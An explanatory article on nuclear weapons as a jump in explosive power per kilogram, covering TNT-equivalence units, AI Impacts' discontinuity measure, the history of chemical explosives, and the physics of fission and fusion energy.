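# Nuclear weapons as a jump in explosive power per kilogram

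## Explosive power per kilogram and how it is measured

Nuclear weapons take their energy from the nuclei of atoms, while older explosives take it from the chemical bonds between atoms. An explosive's power per kilogram is usually compared with that of TNT (trinitrotoluene), a common military explosive of the twentieth century. According to Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, every explosive known in 1940 had less than twice the power of TNT per kilogram. The United States built the first nuclear weapons during the Second World War, and by 1945 the record was about 4,500 times TNT. By 1960 it was about 5 million times.

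Grace wrote about nuclear weapons for AI Impacts, a research group that studies how artificial intelligence may develop, because people sometimes cite them as a precedent for very fast progress in AI. Whether they are a good precedent depends partly on what exactly jumped in 1945, and the answer changes with the unit of measurement.

### Fission, fusion and the first bombs

An ordinary explosive works by rearranging atoms. Its carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen atoms form new molecules that hold less energy, and the difference comes out very quickly as heat and hot gas. A nuclear explosive rearranges the protons and neutrons inside nuclei. The forces there are far stronger, so the same mass of material gives off far more energy.

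Fission is the splitting of a heavy nucleus. When a neutron enters a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the nucleus breaks into two lighter ones, releasing energy and two or three neutrons. Each of those neutrons may split another nucleus. If two of them do so every time, one fission leads to two, then four, then eight, in a chain reaction. Some unstable atoms also split spontaneously, but the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Physics* notes that this natural decay is not enough for a bomb, which needs a self-sustaining chain reaction. Fissile material, which can sustain such a reaction, is scarce. Uranium-235 makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium, and plutonium-239 hardly occurs in nature, so weapon makers have to produce it from the more common uranium-238.

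In fusion, two light nuclei, usually of heavy forms of hydrogen, join into a heavier one and release energy. This happens only at extreme temperatures, hence the word "thermonuclear", and in a hydrogen bomb a fission explosion supplies the heat. Fusion fuel releases more energy per pound than fission fuel. Trinity Atomic Web Site's *General Principles of Nuclear Explosions*, the opening chapter of the US government's standard handbook, equates the complete fission of a pound of uranium or plutonium with about 8,000 tons of TNT, and the complete fusion of a pound of deuterium (hydrogen with one extra neutron) with about 26,000 tons. Thermonuclear weapons use both processes and typically get about half their energy from each.

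The first full test of a hydrogen bomb came just under fourteen years after the discovery of fission. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found that uranium seemed to turn into much lighter elements when neutrons hit it. They wrote to their colleague Lise Meitner, who had escaped to Sweden, and she and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus was splitting. Their interpretation appeared in *Nature* in February 1939, according to the American Institute of Physics timeline *Early Fission Research*. On 16 July 1945 the United States set off the first atomic bomb, in the Trinity test in New Mexico. It dropped a uranium bomb, Little Boy, on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb, Fat Man, on Nagasaki on 9 August. The first full thermonuclear test, Ivy Mike, followed in the Pacific on 1 November 1952 and released roughly five hundred times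 as much energy as Fat Man. Glasstone and Dolan recall in the preface to their handbook, *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, that the 1950 version dealt with bombs equal to thousands of tons of TNT, and that by 1957 the subject had grown to millions.

### The units

The TNT equivalent of an explosion is the mass of TNT that would release the same energy. The energy from a gram of real TNT depends on the size and surroundings of the charge and on how much of the sooty residue burns afterwards. Published values range from about 2,700 to 6,700 joules, so one ton of TNT equivalent is defined by convention as 4.184 gigajoules, or a billion calories. An explosion that releases 10 gigajoules has a TNT equivalent of 10 ÷ 4.184, or about 2.4 tons.

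The yield of a nuclear weapon is the energy it releases when it explodes, expressed as the amount of TNT that would release the same energy. It is usually given in kilotons (thousands of tons) or megatons (millions of tons). Little Boy released about 63 terajoules. A kiloton is 4.184 terajoules, so the bomb's yield was 63 ÷ 4.184, or about 15 kilotons. Stated yields exclude about a tenth of the energy of fission, which is released slowly through radioactivity in the debris.

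The relative effectiveness factor is the mass of TNT that has the same explosive effect as one kilogram of another explosive. If 5 kilograms of an explosive have as much effect as 8 kilograms of TNT, its factor is 8 ÷ 5, or 1.6. When a manual specifies 8 kilograms of TNT, military engineers divide by 1.6 to find that they need 5 kilograms of the other explosive.

These TNT-equivalence factors are less exact than they look. Fuchs, Covino and Baker (2018), in *A Critical Review of TNT Equivalency*, describe a range of methods for measuring them, including the dent an explosive leaves in a steel plate, the height to which it throws a weight and the pressure of its blast in air. Different methods give different results. Nitroguanidine, for example, scores 1.04 on one test and 0.95 on another, which makes it slightly stronger than TNT on the first and slightly weaker on the second. Fuchs and colleagues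 prefer the term "approximate explosive equivalence". Bombs and shells are harder still to rate because bursting the casing and throwing its fragments uses up energy, and Collet, Jaansalu and colleagues (2020), in *TNT Equivalency of Energetic Materials*, a review for a NATO munitions-safety centre, found no common agreement on method. These uncertainties matter a good deal when ranking one chemical explosive against another, but very little for a jump of several thousand times, which would still be very large if the factors were wrong by a factor of two.

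Specific energy is the energy that one kilogram of material releases. For TNT it is 4.184 megajoules by convention. According to the chapter on the Trinity Atomic Web Site, the complete fission of 57 grams of uranium-235 releases one kiloton. A kilogram would therefore release about 17.5 kilotons (1,000 ÷ 57), which is 17.5 million times as much as a kilogram of TNT. This is an upper limit, because a good part of the material in a real bomb never fissions.

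The yield-to-weight ratio is the yield divided by the mass of the complete weapon, in kilotons per kilogram. Wellerstein (2013), in *Kilotons per kilogram*, calculates it for both TNT and Little Boy. A ton of TNT yields 0.001 kilotons and weighs 1,000 kilograms, which gives 0.000001 kilotons per kilogram. Little Boy yielded 15 kilotons and weighed 4,400 kilograms, which gives about 0.0034. The bomb's ratio was therefore about 3,400 times that of TNT, far below the factor of 17.5 million.

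The opening figures come from the same arithmetic. One kiloton per kilogram is a million times the explosive power of TNT, so 5 million times is 5 kilotons per kilogram. That is a little under the 6 kilotons per kilogram that the weapon designer Theodore Taylor gave in 1987 as about the most anyone had achieved. The 1945 figure of 4,500 times TNT is for Fat Man, although Wellerstein's rounded numbers for that bomb (20 kilotons, 4,700 kilograms) give a figure closer to 4,300.

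### Whole bombs and fillings

These comparisons use the mass of the explosive alone for chemical explosives, without casing, fuse or tail fins, but the mass of the whole bomb for nuclear weapons. Very little of a finished nuclear bomb is nuclear explosive. Little Boy, for example, held 64 kilograms of uranium, about 1.5% of its mass. The comparisons therefore understate the jump in explosive power per kilogram.

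AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares the power per kilogram of a whole nuclear bomb with that of bare conventional explosive, and says this mismatch "modestly" understates the jump. That is fair if the correction is to use the weight of the whole bomb on both sides. The Grand Slam, a very large British bomb of the Second World War, weighed about 9,900 kilograms and had the force of about 6.5 tons of TNT, or 0.66 kilograms of TNT per kilogram of bomb. Little Boy's explosive power per kilogram was about 5,200 times that of the Grand Slam, compared with 3,400 times that of the bare explosive.

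Explosive power per kilogram can also be measured by weighing only the explosive filling. Fifteen kilotons from 64 kilograms of uranium is 0.23 kilotons per kilogram, about 230,000 times the figure for TNT and nearly seventy times the figure for the whole bomb. This comparison favors uranium, because it leaves out the heavy apparatus that uranium needs to work as a bomb, whereas a block of TNT needs little more than a detonator. The whole-bomb figure is useful because an aircraft has to carry the entire weapon, while the filling figure better shows what changed in the physics.

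### Progress far above trend

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what one would have expected from the earlier trend. Its size is the number of years by which the advance arrived early. A large improvement is therefore not necessarily a discontinuity. If explosives had been getting ten times better every year, an improvement by a factor of 4,500 would have taken less than four years.

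In the investigation's hypothetical example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year when a new invention took it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken a hundred years at the old rate, but five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts counts a discontinuity of ten to a hundred years as moderate and anything above that as large. It calls a discontinuity "robust" only if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand well outside it. A long standstill followed by a sudden catching-up does not qualify as a discontinuity, because subtracting the years that passed cancels the jump.

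Measured by energy per kilogram, nuclear weapons represent a jump of around seven thousand years on this scale. The researchers chose 38 trends that looked likely to contain discontinuities, but only ten events produced one that was both large and robust.

### Three yardsticks

A discontinuity is a jump in a particular measure, and any technology can be measured in several ways. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* uses the cotton gin, a machine that pulls the seeds out of cotton, as an example. One could track the cotton it cleans per minute in a laboratory, the cotton each worker cleans per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of clean cotton, or the number of injured workers. A new machine might greatly change one of these measures without affecting another. Three measures matter most for explosives, and they give different results.

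Nuclear weapons look most extraordinary when measured by energy per kilogram. This measure determines what a single aircraft or missile can deliver, and it also follows most directly from the physics.

The atomic bomb looks much less impressive when measured by energy per dollar. In 2014 money, AI Impacts puts TNT at about $10,400 per ton. For a Fat Man-type bomb of 1946, it estimates about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent at marginal cost (the price of building one more bomb) and about $111,000 at average cost (the whole programme's bill spread over the nine bombs built by then). On these estimates, the atomic bomb did not improve on TNT's energy per dollar and may have lowered it. The evidence is limited, and the comparison is again uneven, since the TNT price covers the explosive alone while the nuclear price covers much more. Still, the estimates show nothing close to the factor of 4,500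 found for energy per kilogram. Energy per dollar also matters to the wider argument about technology, because some theories of why progress is usually gradual predict smooth gains in value for money much more firmly than in energy per kilogram.

The third measure is damage done, which energy predicts poorly. Nearly all the energy of a chemical high explosive goes into blast, but only about half does in a fission bomb that explodes in the lower atmosphere. By the rule of thumb on the Trinity Atomic Web Site, the blast from a 20-kiloton bomb is therefore roughly that of 10 kilotons of TNT.

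The area a bomb flattens grows more slowly than its energy, because the blast spreads through a volume while a city is more or less flat. The distance at which the blast can knock down a given building grows with the cube root of the energy, and the area flattened grows with the square of that distance. A single explosion of 10,000 tons of TNT would therefore flatten about 460 times the area that one ton would, while 10,000 separate one-ton charges, spaced so that their circles of damage did not overlap, would flatten 10,000 times the area. By blast alone, a 20-kiloton bomb flattens about as much area as several hundred one-ton charges spaced this way.

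Bombs in a real raid don't land that neatly, which narrows the gap somewhat. Fission bombs also do damage through heat and radiation. Around 35% of a fission bomb's energy is released as light and heat, enough to burn skin and start fires at considerable distances. Most of the energy left after blast, light and heat is nuclear radiation, which conventional bombs do not produce.

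## Chemical explosives from black powder to RDX

Chemical explosives improved by a factor of about three in the eleven centuries before the atomic bomb. AI Impacts' data begin in about 800 with black powder, a mixture of saltpetre, charcoal and sulfur that has a relative effectiveness factor of about 0.55. They end in 1942 with hexanitrobenzene, an experimental compound with a factor of 1.8, about 3.3 times as high.

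| Explosive | First made | Relative effectiveness factor | Energy (MJ/kg) | Speed of the reaction (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black powder | about 800 | 0.55 | 3.0 | 400 |
| Picric acid | 1771 | 1.17 | – | 7,350 |
| Nitroglycerin | 1847 | 1.54 | 6.2 | 7,700 |
| TNT | 1863 | 1.00 | 4.6 | 6,900 |
| Dynamite | 1867 | 1.25 | 4.7 | 7,200 |
| RDX | 1898 | 1.60 | 5.3 | 8,750 |
| Hexanitrobenzene | 1942 or later | 1.80 | 7.0 | 9,340 |

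The energies of black powder and TNT come from a table in *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015), and that of hexanitrobenzene comes from the chemistry journal *Synform* (2022). *Preparation of a neutral nitrogen allotrope hexanitrogen C2h-N6* (Qian, Mardyukov and Schreiner, 2025) gives the energy of RDX as 1.15 times that of TNT by weight.

Most of the gain came from nitroglycerin. Black powder had no serious rival for about a thousand years, until Ascanio Sobrero, a chemist in Turin, made nitroglycerin in 1847. This raised the highest available explosive power per kilogram from about 0.55 to 1.54 times that of TNT. Over the next 95 years the record rose by only 17%. AI Impacts fits one slow exponential to the whole period and did not look for jumps before nuclear weapons, because it had not searched thoroughly for older data.

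It is doubtful that hexanitrobenzene should count as the most powerful chemical explosive of 1945. Chemists in wartime Germany proposed a way to produce it on a semi-industrial scale, but Synform dates the compound to 1966 and notes that it decomposes rapidly in moist air. Without it, the 1945 record would belong to compounds rated at about 1.7, such as PETN, which chemists had known since the 1890s. Leaving it out would change the comparison with Fat Man by less than 10%.

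### Where the energy comes from

Burning needs fuel and oxygen. A bonfire draws its oxygen from the air, which can only reach the surface of the wood, so the fire takes hours. An explosive contains its own oxygen. In black powder, the oxygen is in grains of saltpetre, mixed with separate grains of charcoal and sulfur. In nitroglycerin, TNT and RDX, it is attached to nitrogen atoms, a fraction of a nanometer from the carbon and hydrogen in the same molecule.

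When the molecule breaks up, the oxygen leaves the nitrogen and joins the carbon and hydrogen, forming carbon monoxide, carbon dioxide and steam. The nitrogen atoms pair up to form nitrogen gas. Breaking bonds takes energy and forming them releases it, and the explosive gives off energy overall because the new bonds are much stronger than the old ones. The bond in nitrogen gas is one of the strongest in chemistry, which is largely why most chemical explosives contain nitrogen, as Skoltech's *New explosive compound emerges from strange world of high-pressure chemistry* explains.

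Nitroglycerin shows how to calculate the energy an explosive releases. Exploding 227 grams of it produces carbon dioxide, steam, nitrogen and a little oxygen. Forming that much carbon dioxide and steam from carbon, hydrogen and oxygen would release about 1,785 kilojoules, but forming the nitroglycerin from its elements would already have released about 370. The explosion can release only the remaining 1,415 kilojoules, or about 6.2 megajoules per kilogram.

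### Why petrol is not a better explosive

A substance needs more than high energy per kilogram to be a useful explosive. In Grace's table, petrol holds 44.4 megajoules per kilogram, nearly ten times as much as TNT. Animal fat holds 37, and wood holds 16.

The petrol figure leaves out the mass of the oxygen. A kilogram of petrol needs about 3.5 kilograms of oxygen to burn completely, so petrol and pure oxygen together release 44.4 ÷ 4.5, or about 10 megajoules per kilogram. Air is mostly nitrogen, which adds mass but no energy, so burning a kilogram of petrol takes about 15 kilograms of air. That mixture releases 44.4 ÷ 16, or about 2.8 megajoules per kilogram, slightly less than black powder. A car doesn't have to carry the extra mass because it draws in air as it runs.

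Petrol compares far worse by volume. The fifteen kilograms of air needed to burn a kilogram of petrol fill about 12 cubic meters, so a cubic meter of petrol vapor and air holds about 3.6 megajoules. A cubic meter of solid TNT weighs about 1,650 kilograms and holds about 7,600 megajoules, roughly 2,000 times as much. The pressure of an explosion depends on this energy per volume. Slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory (2022) also contrast the much higher energy per volume of solid explosives with that of gases.

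A thermobaric bomb scatters a cloud of fuel and burns it using oxygen from the surrounding air. The largest known one, which Russia tested in 2007, reportedly weighed 7.1 tons and released 44 tons of TNT equivalent, a relative effectiveness factor of 6.2. That is more than three times the factor for hexanitrobenzene, because the bomb doesn't carry most of the oxygen it uses. Its blast starts from a large cloud at a much lower pressure than a solid charge produces, so it is good at knocking down buildings but poor at shattering rock or steel.

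### Energy and power

Wood holds more than three times as much energy per kilogram as TNT but takes hours to release it. Davis writes in the magazine *Los Alamos Science* that the chemical reaction in a typical high explosive is 90% complete within a millionth to a billionth of a second.

This speed comes from detonation. A shock wave runs through the explosive faster than sound, so the material ahead of it stays undisturbed until the wave arrives. The wave compresses and heats the material so violently that it reacts almost at once, and the energy from the reaction keeps the wave going. The explosive needs no strong container because its own inertia holds it in place long enough to react. The pressure just behind the wave reaches a few hundred thousand atmospheres.

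A detonation produces very high power, which is energy released per unit of time. In a solid explosive that weighs 2,000 kilograms per cubic meter and holds 5 megajoules per kilogram, a detonation wave moving at 8,000 meters per second releases 8 gigawatts for each square centimeter of its front. A front of 100 square centimeters, about the size of a palm, releases 800 gigawatts, as much as several hundred large power stations. In a block ten centimeters thick, the release lasts about a hundred-thousandth of a second.

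Black powder normally burns rather than detonates, with the flame passing quickly from grain to grain. PSEMC's *Properties of Selected High Explosives*, a manufacturer's guide, classes explosives that burn at 1,000 meters per second or less as "low", although the boundary is not sharp. Low explosives suit gun barrels because they push on their surroundings instead of shattering them as high explosives do.

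Chemical explosives seem to have gained more in power than in energy per kilogram. RDX holds about 1.8 times as much energy per kilogram as black powder, but its reaction travels about 22 times as fast. The difference is smaller between RDX and TNT. Qian and colleagues' figures show that RDX has 15% more energy by weight than TNT, detonates 27% faster and produces 64% more pressure (34.5 gigapascals against 21.0). RDX's relative effectiveness factor of 1.60 is much closer to the pressure ratio (1.64) than to the energy ratio (1.15). Such factors measure useful effect, which depends partly on power, so they make chemical explosives seem to have improved somewhat more than their energy did.

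### What armies chose

TNT has the lowest factor of any high explosive in the table, yet it became the standard military explosive. Armies cared about strength, but they also needed an explosive that wouldn't go off by accident while it was being made, carried by rail or fired from a gun.

Nitroglycerin is dangerous to handle because a knock can set it off. Alfred Nobel's dynamite of 1867 was much safer because the nitroglycerin was soaked into diatomaceous earth. This inert material made up about a quarter of the weight and lowered the relative effectiveness factor (TNT = 1) from 1.54 to 1.25, a loss that miners and engineers accepted for the added safety.

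Picric acid began as a yellow dye, and armies started filling shells with it in the 1880s. It is 17% stronger than TNT by the usual measure, but it reacts with metals to form salts that explode very easily, which makes it dangerous in metal shells. TNT does not react this way. It also melts at about 80°C, well below the temperature at which it starts to decompose, so factories can melt it with steam and pour it into shells. Germany began filling shells with TNT in 1902, nearly forty years after its discovery.

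Price mattered too, especially in a long war. Ammonium nitrate, a common fertilizer, cost a quarter to a third as much per pound as TNT. It is a weak explosive by itself, but it has oxygen to spare, while TNT has too little to burn all its carbon. Some mixtures of the two, called amatols, score 1.10, a little better than pure TNT. AI Impacts notes that amatol apparently filled the large "blockbuster" bombs of the Second World War.

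RDX took even longer than TNT to come into use. *Discovery and structural elucidation of RDX and HMX* (Kristensen, 2023) traces its history from the late nineteenth century to the mid-twentieth, and mass production began only in the Second World War. Pure RDX is too sensitive for most weapons and decomposes at about its melting point, so factories stirred it into molten TNT. The best-known mixture, Composition B, has a factor of 1.33. The conventional bombs of 1945 therefore carried fillings rated at roughly 1.0 to 1.35, well below the laboratory record of 1.8. The atomic bomb was a somewhat larger jump over these fillings than over the record.

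### The ceiling since 1945

Chemists have kept looking for stronger explosives, with modest results. HMX, a close relative of RDX that came into wide use after the war, has a factor of 1.7. It is expensive, but armies use it where they need high performance. Kristensen calls RDX and HMX the world's most powerful industrial explosives, and chemists knew of both before the first nuclear test.

CL-20, which a US Navy laboratory first made in 1987, has a factor of about 1.9. It releases 6.5 megajoules per kilogram, about 1.6 times the conventional figure for TNT, but its cost has kept it out of general use. Octanitrocubane, first made in 1999, is predicted to reach about 2.4 times TNT, but it is so hard to make that nobody has produced enough for a practical charge.

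In 2022 a group at the Beijing Institute of Technology announced a relative of hexanitrobenzene that releases 7.18 megajoules per kilogram, about 1.7 times as much as TNT. Synform describes this as a new peak for organic explosives, though it is less than 3% higher than hexanitrobenzene's figure. The compound also resists water and acids better than hexanitrobenzene, which may matter more than the extra energy, but it is still a laboratory material.

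According to the same article, adding more nitro groups (one nitrogen atom with two oxygen atoms) to a benzene ring generally raises its energy but lowers its stability. A tradeoff like this is to be expected, because an explosive can release only the difference in strength between its original bonds and the ones that replace them, and the new bonds are already about as strong as such bonds get. Most of the remaining room for improvement is in weakening the original bonds, but a molecule with weak bonds tends to fall apart prematurely.

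Hexanitrogen, a chain of six nitrogen atoms, takes this approach about as far as anyone has managed. Qian and colleagues calculate that it would release 9.2 megajoules per kilogram on turning into ordinary nitrogen, 2.2 times as much as TNT. Its calculated half-life is only 36 milliseconds at room temperature, but more than 132 years at −196°C, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. The team observed a thin film of it at that temperature.

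Karl Christe, a pioneer of nitrogen-only compounds, praised the work on hexanitrogen in Chemistry World, comparing it with the discoveries of buckyballs and graphene. But those forms of carbon have only slightly more energy than graphite, and a very large energy barrier keeps them from turning into it, while hexanitrogen has far more energy to release and a much smaller barrier. Its makers acknowledge in Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of Chemical Energy Storage* that it is not yet a technology for storing energy. It is also plainly useless as a bomb filling. Skoltech and its partners made another compound, from potassium and groups of six nitrogen atoms, but it needs pressures several times too high for practical use.

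Textbook bond energies give an idea of how much energy a chemical explosive could release if stability were no problem. Suppose an explosive consisted of loose atoms, with no bonds to break, although nobody can store a kilogram of them. Nitrogen atoms joining into nitrogen gas would release about 34 megajoules per kilogram, or 8 times as much as TNT. Forming carbon dioxide from loose atoms would release about 9 times as much as TNT, and forming steam about 12 times. No mixture of these products could exceed 12 times.

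Hydrogen is the outlier because its atoms are so light. Single hydrogen atoms would release about 216 megajoules per kilogram when they combined into molecules, about 50 times as much as TNT. Physicists have proposed that metallic hydrogen, which forms under enormous pressure, might store energy on this scale, but no one has shown that it would remain stable once the pressure was removed.

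## Why nuclei store millions of times more energy than chemical bonds

A molecule of TNT and a nucleus of uranium-235 have almost the same mass, at 227 and 235 atomic mass units (one unit is roughly the mass of a proton). The molecule releases about 10 electronvolts when it explodes, and the nucleus releases about 200 million when it splits. (An electronvolt, 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, is the energy an electron gains in crossing a potential difference of one volt.) Fission therefore releases about 20 million times as much energy per kilogram as TNT.

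The figure for TNT comes from its conventional energy value of 4.184 megajoules per kilogram. At that rate, 227 grams of TNT, which contain 6.02 × 10²³ molecules, release 950 kilojoules. Each molecule therefore releases about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, or 9.8 electronvolts.

Most of the factor of 20 million comes from the energy released per particle. A TNT molecule has 21 atoms and releases about half an electronvolt per atom. A uranium nucleus that has absorbed a neutron has 236 protons and neutrons (together called nucleons) and releases about 850,000 electronvolts per nucleon, or 1.8 million times as much. The remaining factor of about 11 comes from weight, because an atom in TNT weighs on average 11 times as much as a nucleon, so a kilogram of uranium has about 11 times as many nucleons as a kilogram of TNT has atoms.

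### Small spaces and high energies

Nuclear energies are much higher than chemical energies mainly because nuclei are so small. Under the uncertainty principle, a particle confined to a region of size r has a typical momentum p of at least about ħ/r, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.055 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A particle of mass m has a kinetic energy of p²/(2m), so the confined particle's kinetic energy is at least about ħ²/(mr²), ignoring the factor of two. *Physics in the information age* (2019) derives the formula this way for rough estimates.

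| Particle | Mass m (kg) | Size of region r (m) | ħ²/(mr²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron in an atom | 9.1 × 10⁻³¹ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.6 electronvolts |
| Nucleon in a nucleus | 1.67 × 10⁻²⁷ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 4.6 million electronvolts |

A nucleon is about 1,800 times as heavy as an electron, which by itself would make its energy 1,800 times lower. But it is confined to a space about 33,000 times narrower, and because energy is inversely proportional to the square of that width, this makes its energy about 1.1 billion times higher. Together, the two effects make a nucleon's energy about 600,000 times an electron's.

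A particle stays in such a space only if a force holds it there with an energy comparable to its energy of motion. The formula therefore also roughly estimates how strongly atoms hold their electrons and nuclei hold their nucleons. *Energy to Confine Particles in a Carbon Atom* (Nave) applies it to carbon-14 and compares the results with measurements. The estimate for an electron is 10.4 electronvolts, and removing the loosest electron from a carbon atom takes 11.3. For a proton in the nucleus, the estimate is 5.6 million electronvolts (MeV), and the measured average is 7.5 MeV per nucleon.

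Electrical attraction pulls an atom's electrons towards the nucleus, but the closer they get, the faster they have to move. *The Feynman Lectures on Physics* explains that this motion keeps the electrons from falling in. The pull and the motion balance at about a tenth of a nanometer from the nucleus, which sets the atom's size. Nucleons attract one another through the strong nuclear force, which is far stronger than electrical attraction but reaches only about a femtometer (10⁻¹⁵ meters), so they have to be very close together. *Order-of-magnitude physics of neutron stars* (2015) calculates that range from the mass of the pion, a particle that carries the force. Confining a nucleon to a space that small takes at least about 10 MeV.

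Identical nucleons cannot share the same quantum state, so in a large nucleus they must fill states of increasingly high energy. *What Are We Talking About When We Talk About Nuclear Reactions* (Potel, 2026) puts the top of this range at about 35 MeV. The attraction between nucleons has to overcome this kinetic energy, leaving about 8 MeV per nucleon of net binding energy. Both figures are rough estimates.

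### The binding energy curve

The binding energy of a nucleus is the energy needed to pull all its protons and neutrons apart. Despite its name, this is energy the nucleus lacks, because the protons and neutrons would have released it when they came together. A reaction therefore releases energy whenever its products hold their protons and neutrons more tightly than the original nuclei did, as Smyth states in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project.

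Binding energy per nucleon rises steeply among the lightest nuclei, peaks near iron, and then slowly declines. It is about 1.1 MeV for deuterium and 7.1 MeV for ordinary helium. Mumpower (2026), in *Nuclear fission*, gives 8.8 MeV for iron-56, about 8.5 MeV for the typical fragments of a split uranium nucleus and 7.6 MeV for uranium-235.

Binding energy per nucleon rises with size among light nuclei because the strong force has a short range. It attracts each nucleon only to its nearest neighbors, and in a small nucleus most nucleons are at the surface, where they have few neighbors. Adding nucleons raises the average number of neighbors.

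The decline comes from electrical repulsion, which acts between every pair of protons in the nucleus, however far apart they are. Iron's 26 protons make 325 pairs, while uranium's 92 make 4,186. Uranium therefore has 3.5 times as many protons as iron but 13 times as many pairs, so repulsion cancels a growing share of the binding as nuclei get larger.

Energy is therefore available from both ends of the curve, by splitting heavy nuclei or joining light ones. When uranium splits, each of its 236 nucleons ends up about 0.9 MeV more tightly bound, for a total of roughly 200 MeV. When deuterium joins with tritium (hydrogen with two extra neutrons), they form a helium nucleus and a free neutron. The two hydrogen nuclei have binding energies of 2.2 and 8.5 MeV, and the helium nucleus has 28.3, so the reaction releases 17.6 MeV. That is less than a tenth of the energy from one fission, but it comes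 from only five nucleons. This fusion reaction therefore releases 3.5 MeV per nucleon, about four times as much energy for its weight as fission.

### The most a kilogram could release

These energies limit how much any nuclear explosive can release per kilogram. According to Mumpower, the complete fission of a kilogram of uranium-235 releases 8.2 × 10¹³ joules, or just under 20 kilotons. About 27 of the 207 MeV per fission comes out too slowly to count towards the yield, nearly half of it as antineutrinos, which pass through almost everything. The remaining energy comes to 17.7 kilotons per kilogram, close to the 17.5 given earlier.

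The main fusion fuel in hydrogen bombs is lithium deuteride, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium. If the lithium is all lithium-6 and everything reacts, each pair of nuclei becomes two helium nuclei and releases 22.4 MeV. That gives 64 kilotons per kilogram, although a rounder limit of about 50 is also common. The fuel could therefore release roughly three to four times as much energy as the same weight of uranium. A mixture of deuterium and tritium could release even more. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the Prospects for Inertial Fusion Energy* (2013) calculates that 12 milligrams of it would match a ton of TNT, or 83 kilotons per kilogram. Real weapons release far less energy per kilogram than any of these limits.

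### Fission releases mostly electrical energy

Most of the energy from fission comes from the electrical repulsion between the two fragments. It is therefore misleading to explain the gap between fission and chemical explosives by saying that chemical reactions use the electromagnetic force and nuclear reactions use the much stronger strong force. This explanation, which is common and which Grace offers as a guess, is broadly right for fusion.

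Robert Serber explains that fission energy has exactly the same origin as chemical energy, the electrical energy of charged particles, in his notes to *The Los Alamos Primer* (2020), an edition of the lectures he gave to the first scientists at Los Alamos in April 1943. The Feynman Lectures also describe the energy of the atomic bomb as really electrical, though it is usually called nuclear.

Coulomb's law gives the energy stored between two charged objects as Z₁Z₂e²/(4πε₀d), where Z₁ and Z₂ are the numbers of protons in each, e is the charge of one proton, ε₀ is the permittivity of empty space (a constant), and d is the distance between their centers. With d in femtometers, this simplifies to 1.44 × Z₁Z₂/d MeV.

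Uranium often splits into barium, with 56 protons, and krypton, with 36. If the two fragments start as touching spheres, their centers are about 11.7 femtometers apart. The electrostatic energy between them is then 1.44 × 56 × 36 ÷ 11.7, or about 248 MeV.

The measured value is lower. Madland's *Total Prompt Energy Release in the Neutron-Induced Fission* gives the fragments of uranium-235 a combined kinetic energy of 171 MeV. The touching-spheres estimate is too high because the nucleus stretches into a long shape with a narrow neck before it breaks, so the fragments are farther apart when they separate. A distance of 17 femtometers in the same formula gives 171 MeV. The repulsion then brings the fragments up to full speed in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds.

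Meitner and Frisch made this estimate in their first paper on fission, *Disintegration of uranium by neutrons* (1939). They calculated about 200 MeV from the size and charge of the nucleus, using a somewhat larger nuclear radius than the modern value. They also found that the difference in mass between uranium and the elements in the middle of the periodic table would supply about that much energy. The two methods are largely independent, so their agreement was good evidence that the nucleus was splitting.

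The strong force reduces the energy that fission releases. Mumpower describes the standard formula, which treats the nucleus as a drop of charged liquid. It has separate terms for electrical repulsion and for surface tension, which comes from the strong force. In this formula, splitting a uranium nucleus into equal halves lowers its electrical energy by about 368 MeV. But two small drops have more surface than one large drop, so more nucleons lose neighbors, which raises the surface energy by about 167 MeV. The split therefore releases about 200 MeV.

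Yet without the strong force there would be no energy to release. It holds the 92 protons of a uranium nucleus inside a ball about 15 femtometers across, despite their electrical repulsion. In chemistry the charges are fewer and much farther apart, usually about a tenth of a nanometer. Two protons at that distance have an electrical energy of only about 14 electronvolts. *Electrostatic Energy*, a chapter of The Feynman Lectures on Physics, uses electrical forces alone to calculate the energy needed to separate a crystal of table salt into ions. The simplest version of the calculation gives 8.9 electronvolts per pair of ions, compared with a measured value of 7.9.

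In fusion, the roles are reversed, and the strong force supplies the energy. Two hydrogen nuclei repel each other electrically, so they have to collide at very high speed to get close enough for the strong force to pull them together. This requires extreme heat. A mixture of deuterium and tritium has to reach about 50 million degrees before it produces more energy than it radiates away.

### What E=mc² explains

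*Time* magazine's cover of 1 July 1946 showed Albert Einstein beside a mushroom cloud with E=mc² written across it. Serber, quoted in MathPages' *Cosmoclast versus Iconoclast*, objects to the popular idea that the equation is essential to the theory of fission. Relativity noticeably changes ordinary mechanics only near the speed of light, and the fragments of a split uranium nucleus fly apart at about 3 to 5% of that speed. Newton's formula for kinetic energy is therefore wrong by well under 1%, and the energy can be calculated from Coulomb's law without considering lost mass.

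Einstein's equation E = mc² implies that a body which gives off an energy E loses a mass of E/c², where c is the speed of light. A kilogram of uranium-235 that fissions completely loses about 0.9 grams once its products have cooled. The products contain as many protons and neutrons in total as the uranium and the neutrons that split it, but in more tightly bound nuclei, which weigh slightly less.

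MathPages disagrees with Serber, arguing that this makes relativity relevant to both chemical and nuclear reactions. A kilogram of TNT also gets lighter when it explodes, but only by about 0.05 micrograms, far too little for a chemist's balance to detect. Both sides have a point, because E = mc² relates the mass lost to the energy released in any reaction, but it cannot explain why uranium loses about a thousandth of its mass while TNT loses about a twenty-billionth. The difference depends on the forces and distances involved.

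Physicists could weigh nuclei accurately, so they could use E=mc² to predict the energy of a reaction before anyone had measured it. Smyth describes an early test in 1932, when John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton fired protons at lithium and produced pairs of helium nuclei. Each pair weighed 0.0185 mass units less than the original lithium nucleus and proton, and flew off with about 17 MeV of energy. This was within 2% of the energy that E=mc² predicts from the lost mass.

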